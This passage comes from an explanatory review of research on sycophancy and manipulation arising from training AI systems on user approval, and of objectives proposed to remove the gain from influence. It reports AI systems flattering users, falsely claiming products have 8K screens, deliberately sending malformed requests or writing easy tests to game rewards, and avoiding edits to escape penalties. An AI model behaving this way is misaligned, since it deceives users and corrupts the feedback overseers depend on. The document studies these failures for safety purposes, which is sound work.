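Simulated users also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations between models and real users with conversations in which another model played the user. Real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic. The simulated users became highly agreeable as soon as they had a reply to respond to, and the gap widened as the conversation went on. If agreeable users are also easier to win over, a simulation could overstate how quickly flattery or a bad argument earns approval, though *PRISM-X* didn't test this.

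Repeating the therapy experiment with real people would be hard to justify because some of them would receive harmful advice, so the later evidence is indirect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used simulated users, some with ordinary views and some with biased ones, and trained an assistant on its own conversations with them. The assistant became noticeably less honest when only 10% of the users were biased. They measured honesty partly by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The result fits the finding about small minorities but doesn't replicate it, because the training data and the measure of harm were different.

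Experiments with real people have involved lower stakes. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

### Heart reactions on Meta AI

Meta has tested on real users how adding one approval signal to training affects a chatbot. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

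Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered about a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on paid raters' judgments, so different versions came out best under the two kinds of feedback.

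People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. They had learned to imitate the moment when people give hearts, without necessarily giving people more reason to be pleased.

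Han and colleagues regard hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction. People whose first day with the chatbot included more hearts were more likely to be using it a week or two later. With this training, replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some of the extra hearts may well reflect more enjoyable conversations. But the reward model gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

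This test gives stronger evidence of how real people respond than a simulation does, but it checked for less serious harm. It didn't measure whether anyone came to believe something false or made a worse decision. Meta also collected the hearts before the training began, so the test didn't include the repeated rounds that let the simulated assistant drift further each time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

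OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a publicly released update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. After the update, the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its language models by rating their answers on several measures at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

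Before the release, the new version did well on the usual tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

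The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because flattery that wins a thumbs up in training can also win one in the trial. The testers instead formed their impressions by comparing the model's behaviour with what OpenAI had said it wanted.

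OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't show how much of the change came from that signal. The company says users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Meta's experiment makes the explanation about feedback more believable, because adding hearts alone changed the model's tone and lowered its helpfulness score. But Meta used a different model and signal, so its results don't establish what happened in GPT-4o.

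OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' judgment. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

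### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In an idealised form of RLHF, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model and $r$ the learned reward. The number $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward reward, and it is larger when the penalty for moving away is weaker.

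Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. If raters pick an agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time, the logistic choice model gives agreement a reward 1 higher than correction. At $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Their weight rises from 0.2 to 1.48 while the weight of corrections stays at 0.8, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time.

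| Strength of training, $\beta$ | Agreement when agreeing scores 1 higher | Agreement when correcting scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same procedure can therefore make a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on which kind of answer gets the higher reward. It can also amplify a modest preference among raters. Agreeing answers won 73% of comparisons, but the trained model can agree more often than that. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at $\beta = 2$ would raise that to just 7%.

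Real answers vary in quality, so the exact condition involves more than one reward for each type. Let $p$ be the starting chance of agreement, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over corrections. After training, the chance of agreement is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$.

Comparing average rewards can therefore be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are well written and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are bad and lose to it 99% of the time. If corrections have a reward of 0, the good agreeing answers score about 0.41 and the bad ones about −4.6, for an average of −0.09. A developer who looked at averages would think the reward slightly favoured correction. But training at $\beta = 1$ raises agreement from 20% to 25%, because the model can drop the bad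 agreeing answers and produce more of the good ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

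They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more corrections on the others. This supports the predicted mechanism. However, the prompts were designed to put pressure on the model, so 30–40% isn't an estimate for everyday questions.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that training on users' thumbs up and thumbs down would produce more sycophancy than training on the ratings of independent judges. A rater may prefer an agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the false belief it agrees with. The second reason should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as users do.

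### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

The remedy they propose is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$k = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the Sydney example, every agreeing answer scores 1 more than every correction, so the penalty is 1. With that penalty, both kinds of answer get the same reward, and the model keeps agreeing 20% of the time no matter how hard it is trained. In the example with good and bad agreeing answers, the penalty is about 0.3, even though agreeing answers already had the lower average reward.

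Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training. The penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks corrections against each other, so the model can still learn to correct people clearly and politely, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they describe a version that uses one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs and holds agreement steady on average.

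Putting the calculation into practice is harder, because during training a developer needs a program that recognises when the user has a false belief and when an answer endorses it. A model may learn to endorse a belief indirectly, by choosing facts that support it, and training against an imperfect detector rewards whatever the detector misses. AI judges had the same weakness in the booking experiment. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among finished answers. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in a full training run, so it isn't yet clear how much usefulness it preserves in practice.

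The penalty also depends on someone being able to tell that a belief is false. A developer can check whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but not whether a user's partner is manipulative.

### How users rated their conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that beliefs of that kind were common in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could distort a person's judgment. They used AI models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

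An assistant can distort a person's *beliefs* by confirming a delusion or inventing information. It can distort *value judgments* when someone relies on it to decide what is right or wrong, and *actions* when someone hands personal decisions over to it, for example by sending a partner messages it wrote. The study mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does next.

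To find out what users thought of conversations like these, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the results with the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, December sample | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs that distortion had happened |
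|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

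The last column is especially important for anyone who wants to learn from ratings. People gave lower ratings when they had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it, but they still gave high ratings when they had adopted a false belief. Lower ratings after regret give a developer some warning that approval was misplaced, but people who don't know they were misled have no reason to lower their ratings.

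Part of this difference comes from the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group aren't surprising. They also saw only one conversation at a time. Someone who sent a message, regretted it and never came back would not be counted as regretful, but might already have left a thumbs up.

The evidence doesn't show that distortion caused the high ratings. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who want reassurance may be more generous than those who want working code. The researchers found the same pattern within different topics, so a simple difference between topics is unlikely to explain it. But they couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer to the same question. Randomly assigning people one answer or the other would address this, as StubHub did with two ways of showing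 a price.

The ratings can also be read more favourably. Many of these users had asked for a verdict or a script and received one, and relying on advice can be sensible. Anthropic emphasises that users were rarely passive victims, since they asked what to do, accepted the answer with little resistance and came back for more. On this view, a thumbs up is good evidence that people got what they asked for (their revealed preferences) but weaker evidence that the advice was good for them (their normative preferences).

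The AI classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale that still allows a good deal of disagreement. The study also covered only one company's assistant. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

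### Whether a reward model repeats the pattern

High ratings matter for training only if they affect the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger groups and checked the results.

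The share of distorting answers changed little. The reward model therefore didn't favor such answers as clearly as users' raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably disfavor them either. This is what one would expect under the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe when the two kinds of answer have similar rewards. Training on this reward model alone would probably leave the problem largely unchanged.

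The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the reward model favours distorting answers in ordinary use. The AI grader also sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, or changed its verdict because of an added phrase such as "you know best".

Approval can also mislead when nobody's judgment is at risk. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people gave in passing, such as "great job", in two public collections of chat logs. The prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for agreeing to an improper request, or encouraged it to go further. Training on all the praise would reward the model for giving in to these users.

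### Learning from programmers in real time

Some developers are more optimistic about training on what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, continually trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect responses, update the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In a trial with users, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

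Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, it must send a correctly formed request to another program. Cursor originally discarded examples with malformed requests, so the model learned to send one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure didn't count. The theoretical chatbot that asks for ratings only after easy tasks avoids bad scores in the same way. Cursor fixed the problem by counting malformed requests as failures.

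The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so this fault was harder to recognise. The company noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will notice that something is wrong. The researchers describe each attempt to cheat as, in effect, a bug report. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

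Their argument is fairly persuasive for code, because what an assistant says about a faulty program doesn't stop it from crashing. It is much less persuasive for personal advice. In the Claude ratings, people who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve of the conversations, so their feedback would not have revealed the problem. Even programmers may keep code with a flaw that takes months to appear. Cursor expects users to respond less often as its model takes on longer tasks, but to judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which should make each response more informative.

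## Training methods meant to remove the gain from influence

An agreement penalty or an AI judge works only if it detects the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Other methods change the training objective so that a system gains nothing by influencing people, even if no one can detect the influence.

### Learning the goal that would have existed anyway

Armstrong and colleagues explain their counterfactual method with an envelope. If a developer tells a system to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the system can't change that goal. If the instruction refers to the envelope's contents an hour from now, the system can put an easy goal inside. The counterfactual method instead tells the system to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own note in the envelope, but that no longer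 changes its goal.

To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a *default policy*, $\pi_0$, which the system doesn't have to follow. For each possible state of the world $\mu$, the designer works out what would happen under the default and which goal $R$ the original process would then have learned:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h),$$

where $h$ is a history of actions and observations. The system's real actions don't appear in the formula, so the process is uninfluenceable. The system can still look for evidence about which world it is in, and so about what its goal is.

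In the simulated career choice, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whichever one she would name. Defining the right career this way corrected the ordinary robot's mistakes. When the new robot knew she would say "banker", it took the money without visiting her first. When both parents would say "doctor", it fetched the stethoscope. When their answers were independent, it made the longer trip to ask the mother. If the parents always agreed, the method made no difference, and both robots averaged 5.2.

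These results depend on the default. If the designer had made walking to the father the default, the father's answer would have counted as correct, and in the first case the robot would have become a doctor. The method moves the choice of whom to ask from the system to the designer.

That choice is harder for a chatbot. The default might be silence, a neutral answer or a list of search results, and each could leave a user with different opinions. The developer also has to estimate what the user would have thought under that default. Withholding the chatbot from a random group would show what people think on average without it, but not what any particular user would have come to want. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify later.

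### Ignoring reward that comes through changes in the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply a similar idea to any part of the world that a system shouldn't use as a means to an end. They call such a part *delicate* if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's political beliefs are an example, since it would be hard to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage.

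Their method separates the routes by which an action earns reward. A recommended article may get a click because the reader already likes the topic. It may also lead to later clicks by making the reader like the topic more. A *path-specific objective* counts the first effect and ignores the second. In symbols, the system chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part of the world would have developed after it. The rest of the world responds to $a$ as usual.

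In one of the paper's examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position counts as delicate, the calculation treats the person as still standing there after the push, so pushing earns nothing and the robot takes the long path.

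The researchers also tried a version of the robot that acted at random 10% of the time. It occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average to 1.43 points. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the robot adapts to changes without trying to cause them. The same flexibility is less reassuring in a chatbot, which could mislead a user by accident and then benefit from the false belief.

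They then used the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They estimated how interests would have developed in three ways: by simulating random recommendations, by assuming a slow drift towards each reader's favourite topic, and by holding interests fixed. All three methods slowed changes in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

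Interests still changed because the simulation has drift built in. Even random recommendations altered them, and accurate ones did so faster. The method therefore also requires the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. If the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise the reader, a recommender can do harm without gaining anything from the change.

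A designer also needs a causal model. Experiments alone can't measure most of the effects over several steps, so the designer has to use a simulator or make further assumptions. Beliefs are hard to observe, and somebody has to make the ethical decision about which parts of a person's life are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual method and training on a frozen model of a person's preferences, are special cases of their method and rely on the same stability assumption.

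### Penalising changes in preferences

A developer who doubts that side effects are harmless can measure them and subtract a penalty from the reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before releasing a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. This model infers users' preferences using the logistic choice model, learns how those preferences change, and predicts how a new recommender would change them.

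Training then scores each recommendation three times. The first score uses the preferences the person has at that moment, and the second uses the ones they started with. The third uses the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The new recommender learns to maximise the sum of these three scores. The table shows the results for simulated users.

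| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary objective | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted, ordinary objective | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, combined objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-sighted, combined objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by moving most users to the same narrow set of preferences. Its choices had slightly negative value by the standards users started with. The combined objective cut engagement by 30% and raised the total of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. The total was expected to rise because the new training maximised it. The result shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy all three standards at once, but it doesn't show that real users would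 be better off.

Real developers can't see users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the training with only the learned model of the users. The recommender trained on the combined objective still did better when they checked the results against the simulated users' true preferences, scoring 15.52 to the ordinary recommender's 3.36. The learned model overestimated the ordinary recommender's score at 7.17 but ranked the two correctly. A developer could use such a model to compare recommenders even if its exact figures were unreliable.

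Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that users with certain preferences were easier to predict, which gave a long-sighted recommender an incentive to push people towards those preferences. The results don't show how strong that incentive is on a real platform. A company might also refuse to give up 30% of its engagement.

The baselines are questionable too. Ideally, the researchers would compare users with people who could see everything available and had full control over how their tastes developed, but nobody has data on such people. A random feed is a practical substitute, but it also shapes its users and has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. The approach also discourages harmless or beneficial changes that the designers forgot to list as safe. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of caution, and they use several baselines so that the system doesn't just keep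 people as they are.

### Asking people after the consequences are known

A chatbot can earn a good rating by giving someone false hopes, without changing what they like. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people who rate advice straight away have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. If $U(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$ to the person, the two kinds of rating reflect

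$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the person believes after the conversation and $P$ is a forecast that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that makes the shopper 90% sure of the screen raises the expected value to 0.8. If the screen isn't 8K, a rating given after delivery would reflect the true value of −1.

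In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the person would probably do after the conversation and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this before rating the conversation. Waiting for real outcomes would take time and expose people to bad advice. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the simulation if the language model doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

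The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the details of three products when the shopper could not. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. With immediate feedback from simulated shoppers, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose.

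They then recruited 200 people online to use one of the two trained assistants in made-up shopping tasks.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the outcome, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

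Users would have rated the misleading assistant slightly higher if the trial had stopped at the end of the conversation. The hindsight model also did better on general tests unrelated to shopping. It scored 0.50 on one set of questions designed to expose invented facts, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.44 before either kind of training.

The assistants' replies were written in advance, and each outcome was a plain fact about a product. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating. One of the assistants trained by Williams and colleagues learned to talk users out of booking trips, and someone who stays at home never finds out that the trip would have gone well. A simulation would therefore have to show people what they missed as well as what they got. Hindsight also gives little protection when a system has changed what someone wants. After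 his conversion, Bob would look back on the conspiracy theories and approve. Liang and colleagues add that advice with a long chain of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also argues that one-off ratings mislead when consequences are delayed, and proposes collecting feedback over a longer period. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a faster signal, the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains. The method shows the model the complaint, checks which words in its original answer now look less likely, and trains the model to avoid them. This can correct mistakes that users notice at once, but not a false claim about a television that the user discovers only when it arrives a week later.

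### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Google DeepMind's method, described by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, relies on judgments made before the outcome. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r(s,a) + A(s,a) \right],$$

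where $s$ is the current situation, $r$ the immediate reward and $A$ the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person or another model. The system gains nothing from what actually happens later, so it learns long-term plans only when the overseer can see the point of each step.

This addresses one weakness of short horizons. In the earlier headline example, the misleading headline scored higher only because its later harm didn't count. An overseer who foresees that harm can lower the misleading headline's score immediately, so that the accurate one scores higher.

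Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step programming task. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training over both steps taught the model to write easy tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model got no later benefit from writing easy tests, so it didn't learn to write them. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, more thorough tests. A chatbot would be doing the same thing if it lowered a user's expectations in one message so that a weak answer pleased them in the next.

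In a simulated grid, a robot had to push one block into a hole. A camera was meant to end the game after the first block, but the robot could obstruct its view and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the published results of the original experiment. The ordinary robot cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the robot cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

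MONA doesn't stop a system from gaining by a single flattering or misleading answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't solve sycophancy, and their analysis shows that the system still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a rater think the action will turn out well. MONA is therefore better suited to preventing manipulation that takes several steps than manipulation that wins approval with one answer.

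It also conflicts with hindsight feedback, because approval must not depend on the outcome. In a loan application task, the researchers based approval on the results of having a second, frozen model complete the task, and the cheating returned. They argue that judging plans in advance, combined with other defences against misleading single answers, will be safer for systems with superhuman abilities.

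The shopping experiment seems to show the opposite, since people gave misleading advice good ratings when they judged it in advance. The two results are compatible because the systems could influence different things. A shopping assistant can mislead a buyer about a television's screen but can't change the screen, so the outcome is more reliable evidence. A system that carries out a long task may be able to alter the record of the outcome, so an independent forecast could be safer. A developer choosing between the methods should ask whether the system can more easily corrupt the forecast or the record of the outcome.

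Relying on an overseer's approval also limits what a system can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025.

Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, as a practical system would have to. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training: 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because the robot had hardly learned to do anything. Longer training might produce a useful robot or bring the cheating back.

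### Which version of the person should judge

All these methods require someone to decide whose judgment counts when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers. The table applies each one over ten steps to Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and to Diana, whom a trainer can nudge into exercising. Both object at first, and their ratings are the same.

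| Objective | Who scores each step | Would it change Bob and Diana? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Yes | Rewards any influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | No | Can't help people improve on that path |
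| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | No | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, looking one step ahead | No | Permits clickbait and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer picks | Depends on the version | The designer has to justify the choice |
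| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | No | May permit only inaction |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge an experience better once it is over. But it lets a system change the preferences used to score it, so the system can increase its reward by influencing Bob even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it.

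Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid holding people to their current preferences. It evaluates the therapy chatbot by the preferences Charlie would have developed without it. This helps if he would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts on his own, but works badly if he would have got worse, because the chatbot then serves those worse preferences. The method also fails to help Derek. Without the assistant's influence, he would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so the assistant still pushes him into a life he dislikes.

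The constrained objective protects Derek by forbidding any change in how his preferences develop. But it would also forbid a music teacher from giving a pupil a taste for jazz. A privileged version of the person, such as an unbiased or better informed one, could approve of the jazz and reject the conspiracy theories. It is hard to decide which version deserves that authority, and even then the system may lead the person away from that version, as happened with Derek's original self.

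Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly good. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes its overall results at least as much as those of inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a version of the person, $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that version expects, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

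Suppose a beginner is considering ten guitar lessons and rates having none at zero. The first five are dull practice, which the beginner rates at −2 each. The last five are spent playing songs, rated at +6 each, so the whole course is worth 20. After the course, the beginner rates practice at −1 and songs at +8, for a total of 35. The course passes because the beginner prefers it to no lessons both before and after taking it, even though the practice is unpleasant by either set of ratings.

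Bob's original self rejects conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes in his case. Only inaction passes in Diana's case too, although many people would want the trainer to help her.

### Whether the choice is really between harm and inaction

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented cases are enough to show that no objective works everywhere, but they don't show how often each would fail in a particular product. For example, a fixed record of initial preferences might work well for an assistant used for a week to book flights, but badly for one that advises a teenager for ten years.

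Part of the argument applies beyond the eight formulas compared. Ratings and the effects of actions don't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, so any other objective based only on these would either let the system convert Bob or stop the trainer from helping Diana.

The charge of excessive caution depends more on how the examples are built. Diana's tired self dislikes each nudge and doesn't value having more energy later. Someone who hires a trainer usually dislikes the exercise but wants the results, like the guitar beginner, so ParetoUD could approve a good training course for that person. The veto is a greater obstacle when a system can produce many versions of someone. A version of Bob that would exist only if the system had misled him can still veto policies that would never mislead him.

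Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a *meta-preference*, a preference about how one's own preferences should change. Including meta-preferences could separate Diana's case from Bob's. Diana might want to come to enjoy exercise, while Bob might want never to become a conspiracy theorist, and their ratings of individual nudges or videos wouldn't reveal these wishes.

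### Influence that people welcome

Teaching and therapy are supposed to change people. A student may come to enjoy a subject they once found pointless, and a patient may stop endorsing a harmful pattern of thought. Training that ignores such changes would give a tutor or therapy chatbot no credit for some of its most useful work, and training that penalizes them would discourage that work. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building these systems. Their critics could fairly add that human teachers and therapists do their work without a formula for who a person should ideally become.

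Consent is one way to tell welcome influence from unwanted influence. Diana can agree to a training programme that includes reminders she won't enjoy, while Bob never asked anyone to change his politics. But consent can go out of date. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier and her present wishes. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

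Alice could avoid some of this conflict by deciding in advance how she can withdraw her consent. She might tell the assistant to remind her once of her earlier request and then do as she says. That would preserve both her original plan and her right to abandon it, but it wouldn't help if the assistant had been soothing her worries for months beforehand. The wording of a request for consent also matters, since a system can ask a leading question about consent as easily as about a flight.

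Consent means more when it is based on accurate information. When Elizabeth reminded Miguel of his marathon, she influenced him with a true and relevant fact. Hindsight feedback encourages something similar in a shopping assistant, because it removes much of the reward for raising false hopes. But truth isn't a sufficient test of influence, since the sheet of past returns misled investors with true numbers, and a chatbot can likewise choose facts that favour its sponsor. Accuracy is also little help in judging a therapy exercise that works through practice and habit.

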